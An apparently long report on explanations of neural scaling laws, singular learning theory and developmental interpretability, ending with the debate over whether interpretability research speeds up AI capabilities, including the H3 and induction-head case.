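Three months after the 2020 scaling paper, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argued in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that the exponent of the power law is set by the data's intrinsic dimension, *d*, which is the number of independent ways in which the data can vary. For example, photographs of one teapot on a turntable may each contain thousands of pixels, but they differ only in angle, so their intrinsic dimension is one.

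They assumed that a network learns a smooth function of *d* variables by dividing their range into small cells and fitting a straight-line approximation in each. If every variable runs from 0 to 1 and each cell has side *s*, there are *s*^(−*d*) cells, and the network needs a number of parameters *N* in proportion. A straight line misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to *s*², and the loss grows as the square of the miss, or *s*⁴. Since *s* is *N*^(−1/*d*), the loss falls as

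*L* ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*).

Halving the loss takes 2^(*d*/4) times as many parameters, where *d* is the dimension. That is 4 times as many when *d* is 8 and nearly 10,000 times as many when *d* is 53, the value that would give the exponent of 0.076.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate other networks with random weights and 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated *d* from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors, and 4 divided by the measured exponent was almost equal to it. For the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, however, they measured a dimension of at least 90, not the 53 that its exponent implies. The theory allows this because 4/*d* is only the lowest exponent to expect, and a function with a simple structure is easier to learn than its dimension suggests. But the theory then predicts only that the exponent for language is above about 0.04. The Chinchilla exponent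 of 0.35 makes the mismatch worse, since it corresponds to a dimension of about 11. Sharma and Kaplan's method of estimating dimension is also unreliable above about 20.

They and three Google researchers extended the theory to the amount of training data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), which separated two kinds of scaling. In resolution-limited scaling, one resource is scarce and the other is practically unlimited. Adding the scarce resource divides the data more finely, so the exponent depends on *d*. In variance-limited scaling, the plentiful resource grows while the scarce one stays fixed. For example, as a network trained on the same hundred examples gets wider, its loss approaches that of an infinitely wide network. The remaining gap comes from random variation, which shrinks as one over the width whatever the data.

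Small networks matched the variance-limited exponent of 1 very closely. For resolution-limited scaling on ordinary image datasets, Bahri and colleagues called the relation between exponent and dimension "less clear". Adding noise to the images changed the exponent considerably, but merging the categories into broader ones did not.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the variance-limited case has limited relevance to current training, because developers usually increase model size and data together. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) objects to treating variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling as separate regimes, because in any run the bottleneck resource has a data-dependent exponent and the others have an exponent of 1. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) points out that it is also unclear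 how these theories carry over to large language models.

### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from a different puzzle, which was why loss falls smoothly with scale while individual skills appear suddenly. They proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A skill might be a fact or a rule for continuing a list of numbers.

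Suppose that each prediction needs one skill, and that the *k*-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(*a*+1)). Training lowers the loss fastest by teaching the common skills first. Once a model has the first *n*, it still does badly on every prediction that needs a rarer one. The share of such predictions is the sum of the remaining frequencies, and

(*n*+1)^(−(*a*+1)) + (*n*+2)^(−(*a*+1)) + … ≈ *n*^(−*a*) / *a*.

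The loss above the floor therefore falls as *n*^(−*a*). How fast that is depends on how common the rare skills are:

| Skills the model has | Predictions that need a missing skill, *a* = 1 | Predictions that need a missing skill, *a* = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 30% |

The last column uses the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, a family of open language models from EleutherAI. On this account, language models improve slowly because predicting text requires a very large number of rare skills.

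If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is *a*, and the exponent for data is smaller. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples of it, the rarest skill a model can learn from *D* examples has a frequency proportional to 1/*D*. *n* therefore grows as *D*^(1/(*a*+1)), and the loss falls as *D*^(−*a*/(*a*+1)).

The researchers built an artificial task to check that the mechanism could work. Each input contained 100 random bits and named one of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. The network had to determine whether the number of ones among three bits specific to that subtask was odd or even. It learned each subtask abruptly, but its average loss fell smoothly. Even in this task, some exponents didn't match the theory. When *a* was 0.4, the predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45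 because the network learned many subtasks faster than expected.

Finding skills in a real language model was harder. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, predicted confidently and correctly, and computed the gradient of the loss for each one. Two tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so the team sorted the tokens into 400 groups by similarity. Many groups made sense, such as one that contained continuations of numerical sequences.

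The theory also predicts the sizes of these groups. With *a* at 0.083, size plotted against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This is weak support, because slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that covers almost every value reported for language models. On their artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave −1.1. They had also left out tokens that a model can predict by copying earlier text, partly because the method had trouble grouping them. Induction heads make these predictions, and they are the best-documented case of a skill that appears suddenly.

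For most tokens, the Pythia models' predictions improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues attributed this to those tokens depending on several skills at once. This explanation makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because one skill can account for a sudden improvement and several can account for a gradual one. They called the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest".

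*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that researchers can identify the skills only after training, that the groups often don't match any skill a person would recognise, and that the theory doesn't account for how skills build on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady rate. This makes the exponents for size and training steps equal, which fits published measurements better. If the *k*-th skill has a frequency of exactly 1/*k*, both models fail because they predict no improvement with size.

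### Overlapping features

The third explanation draws on interpretability research. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, published a small model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than its layers have dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a version of that model to explain why wider networks have a lower loss.

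A network can represent a feature, such as a word or a concept, as a direction in the space of its activations. If the width is *m*, at most *m* directions can be perpendicular to each other. If the network represents more than *m* features, some directions overlap, and when one feature is active the network also weakly detects the features that overlap with it.

An arrow of length 1 has *m* entries whose squares add up to 1, so the average squared entry is 1/*m*. The overlap between two unrelated arrows behaves like one of these entries, so its square also averages 1/*m*. That is 0.001 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00025 at 4,000. The loss falls as 1/*m* if it comes from the squared error that the overlaps cause. Arranging the arrows carefully hardly helps when there are many of them. For 50,000 arrows in 1,000 dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least about 0.00098.

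Liu and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of up to 10,240 features into *m* numbers and reconstruct it. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features to zero, so the network represented only the common ones. The loss was then the total frequency of the missing features, as in the quantization model, and its exponent depended on those frequencies. When they reversed the weight decay, so that it pushed every vector towards a length of 1, the network represented all the features with overlapping vectors. The exponent was then close to 1 whether the frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law or linearly. Only very uneven frequencies raised it, to about 2*a* once the quantization model's *a* exceeded 0.5.

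They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used its list of weights in the network's last layer as its arrow. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*. The loss above a fitted floor fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models. Both values are near the predicted 1 but differ from it by more than their margins of error.

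The overlaps are the weaker part of this evidence, because arrows pointing in random directions would also overlap by 1/*m*, whether or not the overlaps caused the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that measurements of the last layer do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The toy model's exponent is also less universal than it first appeared. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds the 1/*m* law only above a critical width, below which the loss depends only weakly on width. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) measured an exponent of 1.30 in a similar setup.

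### Which account fits best?

The three accounts make different predictions about what happens to the exponents when the data changes.

| Account | What sets the exponent | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | The number of ways the data varies, *d* | At least 4/*d* for model size | A reliable measurement of *d* below 4 divided by the exponent |
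| Quantization model | How quickly skills become rarer | *a* for size, *a*/(*a*+1) for data | A data exponent as large as the size exponent |
| Superposition | The geometry of overlapping directions | About 1 for width, for most kinds of data | An exponent for width that shifts with the frequencies of features |

The evidence against the quantization model is the most direct. Michaud and colleagues compared their prediction with the exponents in the Chinchilla paper, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Given the size exponent, their formula predicts 0.25 for data, which is closer to 0.28 than the 0.34 that equal exponents would give. They acknowledged that results across studies were too messy to settle the question. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the exponents to 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. With the corrected size exponent, the formula predicts 0.26 for data, well below 0.37, while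 equal exponents would give 0.35, which is almost right.

Variance-limited scaling also gives a width exponent near 1, so measuring one doesn't prove the superposition account. Liu and colleagues argue that variance-limited scaling doesn't apply to language models, because they have far more features to represent than dimensions. That is plausible, but a better test of the superposition account would be to change how often features appear in the training text, at several model widths, and see whether overlaps between features predict the change in loss.

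Superposition also covers only part of a network. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined it with separate arguments about depth and training time:

*L* = *c*_D / *D*^(1/3) + *c*_m / *m* + *c*_ℓ / ℓ + floor,

where *D* is the number of training tokens, ℓ is the number of layers and each *c* is a constant fitted to measurements. They attribute the exponent of 1/3 to softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and the 1/ℓ to layers that each reduce the error independently, so that their mistakes average out. Because the number of parameters grows as *m*²ℓ, the best shape keeps width and depth in proportion. Both then grow as *N*^(1/3), and so the exponent for model size is also 1/3.

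This agrees well with Chinchilla's 0.35 and 0.37, and Liu and Gore found that the formula fits the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models. But they fixed the exponents in advance and left out Chinchilla runs with little training text, where the formula clearly fails. They call their hypothesis plausible but say it needs more verification. Superposition is the best supported of the three explanations for language models, mainly because it gives roughly the right exponent without requiring an estimate of some property of the text.

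### Effects on how people train models

There is no known published case of a developer changing how it trains a large language model because of one of these explanations. In the nearest cases, researchers used a theory to interpret results, or the practice came before the theory.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) uses the formulas of Bahri and colleagues as a diagnostic for MIST, a family of chemistry models. It reports an exponent of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data. From these, the developers inferred that their data had a dimension of at least about 7.4 and that more data would help more than a larger model. They could have reached the second conclusion from the measured exponents, without the theory of dimension.

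*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking the quantization model to a large training run. The team, at the Allen Institute for AI, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than the original to reach the same loss on web text. The team adapted the quantization model to explain why a network that can express more kinds of computation should learn more efficiently. But the design came from earlier work on which problems each kind of layer can solve, and other developers had already trained similar hybrids.

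The idea that models learn skills in an order can be applied to choosing training data. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Skill-It, a 2023 method by Chen and colleagues, picks the mixture of training text based on which skills depend on which others. It defines skills from the data rather than using the groups that Michaud and colleagues found. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the quantization model to derive a joint formula for model size and unique text, in which a larger model helps less when unique text is scarce. A team short of text could use such a formula, though the derivation doesn't settle its exact form.

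Liu and colleagues suggested that developers could encourage superposition to get the same performance from smaller models. They cited nGPT as support, a transformer design that keeps activations and rows of weights at length 1 and trains faster. Its success is consistent with their theory, but they were reinterpreting a constraint that others had already introduced. They also expected weight decay to suppress superposition, which would give developers a reason to use less weight decay. They did not test this prediction on a language model.

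Training teams need the scaling curve more than an explanation of it. They can measure the exponent with a few small runs, and they would plan the large run the same way whatever caused the exponent. The theory behind muP was more useful to them because it specified settings that nobody could infer from a loss curve. An explanation of scaling would be similarly useful if developers could use it to make the curve steeper. Sharma and Kaplan suggested that the best network designs would map data to the fewest dimensions, and Bahri and colleagues proposed using dimension as a target for automated searches over designs.

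The most specific advice so far concerns a model's shape, the ratio of its width to its depth. From the constants they fitted to Chinchilla, Liu and Gore calculate that the best ratio is about 64. Any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the loss above the floor by less than 5%, and GPT-3's ratio of 128 is within that range. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) compared 152 shapes at twelve sizes, looking for an internal measurement that identifies good ones, but the clearest pattern it reports is for models of 10 million to 50 million parameters. For now the theory mostly confirms shapes that developers had already found by trial.

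## 2022 to 2026: singular learning theory and the study of stages in training

The explanations of power laws concern a model's average loss. Singular learning theory addresses why a network ends up with one internal solution rather than another that fits the data about as well, and why it sometimes switches abruptly between such solutions.

The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe set out singular learning theory in a 2009 book. Its connection with AI safety began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher interested in alignment, emailed the mathematician Daniel Murfet to ask whether the theory was relevant. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet recalled ignoring the first email. He later turned most of his research to the subject. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (July 2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and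 colleagues proposed developmental interpretability, the study of how structures form inside a network during training. Much of the work since then has come from Timaeus, a non-profit that Hoogland, Murfet and others run.

### Room around a solution

Classical statistics usually assumes that different settings of a model's parameters give different predictions. Watanabe calls models that meet this and a related condition regular, and all others singular. Neural networks are singular. For example, a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* makes the same predictions with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 as with *a* = 1 and *b* = 6. If the correct output is always zero, setting *a* = 0 gives perfect predictions whatever *b* is.

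The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the set of good parameter settings around a solution shrinks as the allowed extra loss, ε, gets smaller. Suppose the loss rises as *w*² when a parameter moves a distance *w* from its best value. To stay within ε of the lowest loss, *w* must be smaller than √ε, so the range of acceptable values shrinks as ε^(1/2). If the loss rises as *w*⁴, the range shrinks only as ε^(1/4), and if the parameter doesn't affect the loss, the range doesn't shrink at all. For a whole network, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

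In simple cases, the exponents for separate directions in parameter space add up to λ. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has a λ of 500. If the loss instead rises as a square in 300 directions, as a fourth power in 200 and not at all in the other 500, λ is 150 + 50 = 200. Halving the remaining excess loss then takes about 200 more bits of information about the parameters. A lower λ therefore means a simpler solution, in the sense that the data have to determine less about its parameters.

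### When the more complex solution wins

Watanabe's main results are about Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that predict the data well. After *n* examples, a setting with loss *L* has a weight proportional to e^(−*nL*). Settings more than about 1/*n* above the best nearby loss count for little, so the weight of a whole solution is roughly e^(−*nL*) times the volume of settings within 1/*n* of its lowest loss. That volume is about *n*^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy, leaving out smaller terms:

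*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*.

The solution with the lowest free energy has the most probability. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity, but the first grows much faster with *n*. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one with a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 40:

| Examples, *n* | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution | Preferred |
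|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 766 | simple |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,268 | simple |
| 31,000 | 15,603 | 15,604 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,461 | complex |

The switch is sudden. By this formula, the simple solution is about 10,000 times more probable at 30,000 examples, but the complex one is more than 6,000 times more probable at 32,000. If two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one is always more probable, by a factor of a million when λ differs by 1 and there are a million examples.

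Developers instead train language models by adjusting a single setting of the parameters with gradient descent. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, treat the Bayesian process as an analogy that suggests what to look for. The analogy has some support in very small networks. Zhongtian Chen, Murfet and others found in 2023 that both Bayesian learning and gradient descent made rapid transitions between ways of encoding data, and that the estimated coefficient jumped at the same time.

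### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced a local version, which describes the surroundings of one trained model, and a way to estimate it, in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Starting from the trained parameters, a program takes many small steps. Each step combines a gradient update, some random noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is

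λ ≈ *n*β × (average loss along the way − loss at the start),

where β is a setting that controls how far the noise can push the loss up. Every direction in which the loss rises as a square contributes 1/2 to this product, every fourth-power direction contributes 1/4 and every free direction contributes nothing, so the total is the coefficient.

The estimate has weak foundations. The coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers also apply the estimator to partly trained models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge, and that choosing its settings can take considerable effort when the true value is unknown. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (2025), which studies networks that suddenly generalise long after memorising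 their training data, needed such tuning just to keep the sampler numerically stable. Murfet told AXRP that it was a mystery why the method worked even for deep linear networks, one of the few cases where the true coefficient is known.

The most serious problem showed up in a larger model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that under standard settings the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained model. When the pull back toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. When they confined the measurement to the region where predictions stay the same, the estimate did not settle on one value, and it grew about 16-fold when they raised its main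 setting 100-fold. The absolute number therefore means little, though comparisons between components or checkpoints under identical settings can still be informative.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters. They marked a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, and then searched the model for changes that coincided with each stage:

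| Training steps | Change they found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model starts to learn from earlier text |
| after 17,000 | None |

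A second model, with 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear formula from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on ordinary inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and its estimated local learning coefficient fell sharply. The average loss improved steadily over this period, so tracking it alone would not have shown the decline on large inputs.

Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. Setting the boundaries before looking for changes is a sensible precaution, but a researcher who tries enough measures will find one that changes in almost any window. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that changes in the coefficient cause the changes in the model, and they say that existing theories can't explain the stages in which the coefficient falls.

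Later work at Timaeus, by George Wang and others in 2025, estimated the coefficient for one component at a time, holding the rest of the network fixed. According to Ji and colleagues, its main result was to separate the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms were already known. The method lets researchers find which head changed, as well as when.

### A test on a billion-parameter model

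Timaeus wrote in its review of 2024 that it had scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". Researchers have since applied related methods to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers for reinforcement learning. Measuring models this large is easier than showing that the results are meaningful, because researchers rarely know the models' real mechanisms.

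Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, therefore first found a mechanism without using the theory. They switched off parts of Pythia-1B and, of its 144 attention heads and other components, identified 26 that help it choose the right closing bracket. They then compared, at 154 points in training, each component's geometry with how much removing it changed the model's predictions.

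In the finished model, the estimated coefficients ranked the components in a similar order to removal, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the same order). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in a component's curvature (how steeply the loss rises around its weights) tracked changes in its importance with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was nearly as high, 0.50, when the component's own importance was replaced with the typical importance of all components, so most of the match came from a trend across the whole model.

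A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with importance for the 118 components outside the bracket mechanism, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a component already in use grows more important by getting stronger along directions that are already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect a dangerous ability as it strengthens, although it comes from one model and one artificial task.

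They also found that effects beyond ordinary curvature, which distinguish Watanabe's theory, hardly mattered near the trained model. At one setting, these effects made up about 0.03% of the estimate. Researchers could get almost the same estimate from the Fisher information, an older measure of how strongly predictions depend on the parameters. By contrast, Hoogland and colleagues had found that standard curvature statistics missed the stage boundaries in their small regression model. The two groups studied very different models, and the sampler's tendency to wander may account for part of the disagreement.

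### Choosing data to shape a model

The same theory suggests a way to change what a network learns. Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities in *Structural Inference* (2025). A susceptibility measures how much a component's room for variation changes when a particular kind of text becomes slightly more common in the data. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet do this calculation in reverse, choosing an internal change and solving for the change in data that should produce it.

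Their first test used the same 3-million-parameter design. They measured the susceptibilities of its 16 attention heads on a large part of the training text and picked out the tokens most closely tied to the induction heads. Then they trained models from scratch, multiplying those tokens' contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models for each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher weights made them form sooner, and models with a weight of 4 often had three of them instead of the usual one or two.

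The useful result is that the measurement identified the relevant tokens, since a model deprived of repeated patterns would not be expected to learn to copy them. Wang and Murfet claim to have changed when a structure forms, but they don't claim to have made the model cheaper to train.

Their second test is more interesting. Transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was well formed, but the training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket in an invalid order. A model could score perfectly in training either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Wang and Murfet compared models that had learned each rule, found the training examples that affected the two differently, and generated more like them. They then trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on the missing strings:

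| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| More strings with almost equal counts | 49.7% |

All 100 models in the middle row learned to count. The researchers had meant the last dataset to make counting more complex, but it simplified both rules, nesting more than counting. The theory predicted the right direction but not the mechanism. Wang and Murfet suggest this may be because the theory describes tiny changes in data and theirs were large. They also needed trained examples of both solutions before they could steer between them. A developer worried about an unknown bad solution in a large model wouldn't have such examples.

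### The safety case and dual use

In *Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland described the aim as tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing the sudden onset of (dangerous) capabilities". On the AXRP podcast, Murfet gave an argument that builds on a claim by Nate Soares of MIRI that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Developers mostly align models by changing the training data, for instance with human feedback. Patterns that explain a great deal of the world, such as arithmetic and perhaps planning, may leave deeper traces in a network than the behaviour developers add afterwards. If conditions change, the shallower structures may break first. Murfet wants tools to tell deep structures from shallow ones, but described this as an optimistic story without much support yet.

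In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares AI to steam engines, which became safer once engineers had a science of them. The comparison also weakens his argument, because Sadi Carnot founded that science in 1824 with a question about performance: how much work an engine could get from its heat.

Murfet has discussed the dual-use question more openly than most. He told AXRP that he was "very uncertain as to how to compute on these trade-offs". He thought the theory would add little risk if developers could reach dangerous systems without any deep new insight. If they got stuck, a theory of how data becomes structure could help them design better networks, and he said he would have to reconsider. He leaned towards the first possibility because "capabilities progress requires essentially no theory", while alignment may need a great deal. By then muP had already shown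 that theory could improve training, and Muon was another example a few months later.

In 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute to form Resolution, a non-profit whose founders include Murfet and Geoffrey Irving, the early advocate of scaling at DeepMind. Resolution expects Timaeus's theory to identify when to intervene in training, which it calls "the knobs", and other research to work out the settings. It plans to publish quickly and openly by default, "subject to dual-use review". That is a firmer commitment than case-by-case judgement, but it does not specify what would fail the review.

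### The sceptics

Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A Bayesian learner favours solutions that take up more of the parameter space, but whether those solutions generalise depends on how the network's parameters map to functions. As an example where the preferred function need not be simple, he described a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials and meets the theory's conditions. A commenter replied that the example also has many ways of representing the zero function, so it was unclear which function would count as simpler under the theory. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré suggested that much of the dispute came from applying the theory to a question it wasn't designed for.

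Dmitry Vaintrob raised a more damaging objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Watanabe's formula is exact for a fixed model in the limit of infinite data, but for a network with very many parameters, the error at any finite amount of data could be enormous. The Chinchilla ratio of twenty training tokens per parameter is far from that limit. The measurements by Ji and colleagues are consistent with this objection, since the team found no clean set of constrained directions to count.

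The other gap is between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best understood method for singular models, but Wang and Murfet call its link to gradient descent "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) narrows the gap slightly by showing that gradient descent with added noise drifts towards the solutions with the most room around them. This result holds only for small learning rates and smooth enough networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by theorists outside the programme, presents it as pursuing the same goal as their own work with different mathematical tools.

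The sceptics have the stronger argument about large models, since the theory doesn't yet predict when a particular language model will acquire a skill, or which skill. The experiments on small models give a limited reason to continue the research, because measurements inspired by the theory did identify which data to change.

### Possible uses in training

Data selection is the most developed route. The induction experiment showed directly that reweighting text can make a structure form earlier, and a company could do the same for a structure that improves its product. But Wang and Murfet trained a model, measured it, and then trained the same design again. A developer would want to measure a small model and use the resulting data weights to train a much larger one, as muP does with learning rates. That would require evidence that susceptibilities carry over between sizes. The method would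 also have to beat existing ways of choosing data, which aim at test scores directly. Adjusting the data during training is planned as future work.

Training schedules based on these stages are still only a proposal. Resolution hopes to learn which periods of training matter most and use that knowledge to change post-training, the phase after the main run. A team could, for instance, add particular data just before the stage in which a skill forms. However, Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries between stages by smoothing a curve of measurements from the run, and a team can't be sure that a curve has levelled off until it sees later measurements. Stages would be easier to use if their timing in larger models were predictable, as loss is.

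Early detection of failed runs would be worth the most money, since one bad run can waste months of compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the local learning coefficient can distinguish models that have the same training loss, and the small regression model became fragile in a way that its ordinary loss did not reveal. But researchers found that fragility by testing unusual inputs, which a team can do without the theory. A useful detection method would have to flag bad runs before those tests did, without flagging good ones. The published experiments mostly look back at completed runs, so they don't show how often the method would meet either requirement. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* rules out large training runs, so the companies that train the largest models would have to test this at full scale.

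## 2023 to 2026: what the case predicts for interpretability

In 2023 interpretability researchers began to argue publicly about whether their work could speed up AI. They had a concrete case, because the designers of a new kind of network had credited the induction head as an inspiration. The dispute resembled the one over the scaling team, but it began before anyone could point to a large model that interpretability findings had improved.

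### Whether to publish

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, asked in a 2023 forum post whether mechanistic interpretability researchers should publish their findings. They concluded that no general rule works, because the decision depends on how much a result helps alignment relative to capabilities. They recommended publishing low-risk results widely and sending the others to a few trusted people first. They also expected a handful of publications to account for most of the effect. A researcher who has published several minor results without harm has therefore learned little about what a major one would do.

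Hobbhahn and Chan accepted that interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities so far, since most advances had come from broad ideas and trial and error. But they didn't find this very reassuring, because if a better understanding of networks helps alignment and capabilities about equally, the lack of capability gains may only mean that interpretability isn't yet good enough to help either.

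One commenter went further and wrote that "it's all one tech tree". Quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs, and the commenter doubted that neural network theory has separate branches for building a powerful system and for aiming it. Lucius, a contributor to the post, said that real understanding would mean being able to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without numerical optimisation. He thought anyone who could do this would probably also see how to build much better networks, because people had found the current designs mostly by guesswork.

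Another commenter replied that many people are trying to get more out of training and finding it hard, so researchers who aren't trying probably won't do it by accident. One objection is that the physicists who discovered nuclear fission were not working on weapons. The history of training methods gives the reply some support, because Baidu, DeepMind and Keller Jordan all set out to improve training. But Greg Yang and Edward Hu ended up with muP while trying to understand when networks learn features, so a researcher's aim is a fair but not fully reliable guide to where the work will lead.

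Several people favored publishing even if some results also advance capabilities. Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so a published result should help the smaller field more in relative terms. A commenter from the University of Melbourne said that academics will publish something anyway, and that it would be better to draw them into interpretability, even its dual-use parts. Stephen Casper, another contributor, noted that making a network easier to interpret often makes it perform worse, and that RLHF had already changed the world far more than interpretability had.

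Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, cared less about publication than about what people choose to study. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding. He gave induction heads as an example of a direct effect that concerned him. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted a large interpretability community that shared its results only internally.

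### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The argument began with H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a design from December 2022. It replaces most attention layers with state space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, the computation needed for a passage of *n* tokens grows as *n*² with attention and as *n* log *n* with H3. For 100,000 tokens, that is 10 billion operations with attention and about 1.7 million with H3, ignoring constant factors.

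Layers that replace attention with a summary that takes less compute had been poor at associative recall, in which a model sees pairs such as a letter and a number, then sees one of the letters again and has to give its number. Induction heads do nearly the same thing. The H3 team sketched how a two-layer attention model solves the task, following the construction in the induction-head paper, and used the sketch to work out what their own layers lacked. The paper on Hyena, a successor to H3, also thanks interpretability researchers.

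The post's author didn't expect either design to speed up AI much, and thought this type of network was unlikely to become the state of the art. A reply, apparently by Chan, said that designers had credited interpretability with gains before, but that as far as he knew none had reached the best models or lasted as models grew. He cited the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's claim that simple methods with more compute eventually beat designs with human knowledge built in. Somebody asked which built-in structures had survived besides attention. The answer was residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), better ways of encoding word position, and layer normalisation.

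The doubt about this type of network now looks mistaken. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that only a quarter of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use full attention. The rest use a mechanism that needs less compute and whose memory is a 128 × 128 table however long the text is. The Allen Institute's Olmo Hybrid makes a similar trade-off. The mechanism in Qwen3.5 comes from research on linear attention, not from H3, so Chan may still be right about H3. It is hard to say how much the later hybrids owe to the study of induction heads.

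Another commenter thought the lack of capability gains proved little, because interpretability had produced just as few gains in alignment. They said more and better papers had used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, and that the capabilities papers all relied on Anthropic's work on transformers. The commenter blamed the exploratory style of that work and recommended studying models' values instead. Others replied with examples of alignment uses, such as steering a model by adding a vector to its activations.

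The best reply was that capabilities may be easier to advance because there are many ways to do it, in which case one more way adds little. If there are few ways to align a model, one that works could be very valuable. This argument fits the modest gains from hyperparameter transfer and a better split of compute.

### From attention sinks to a released model

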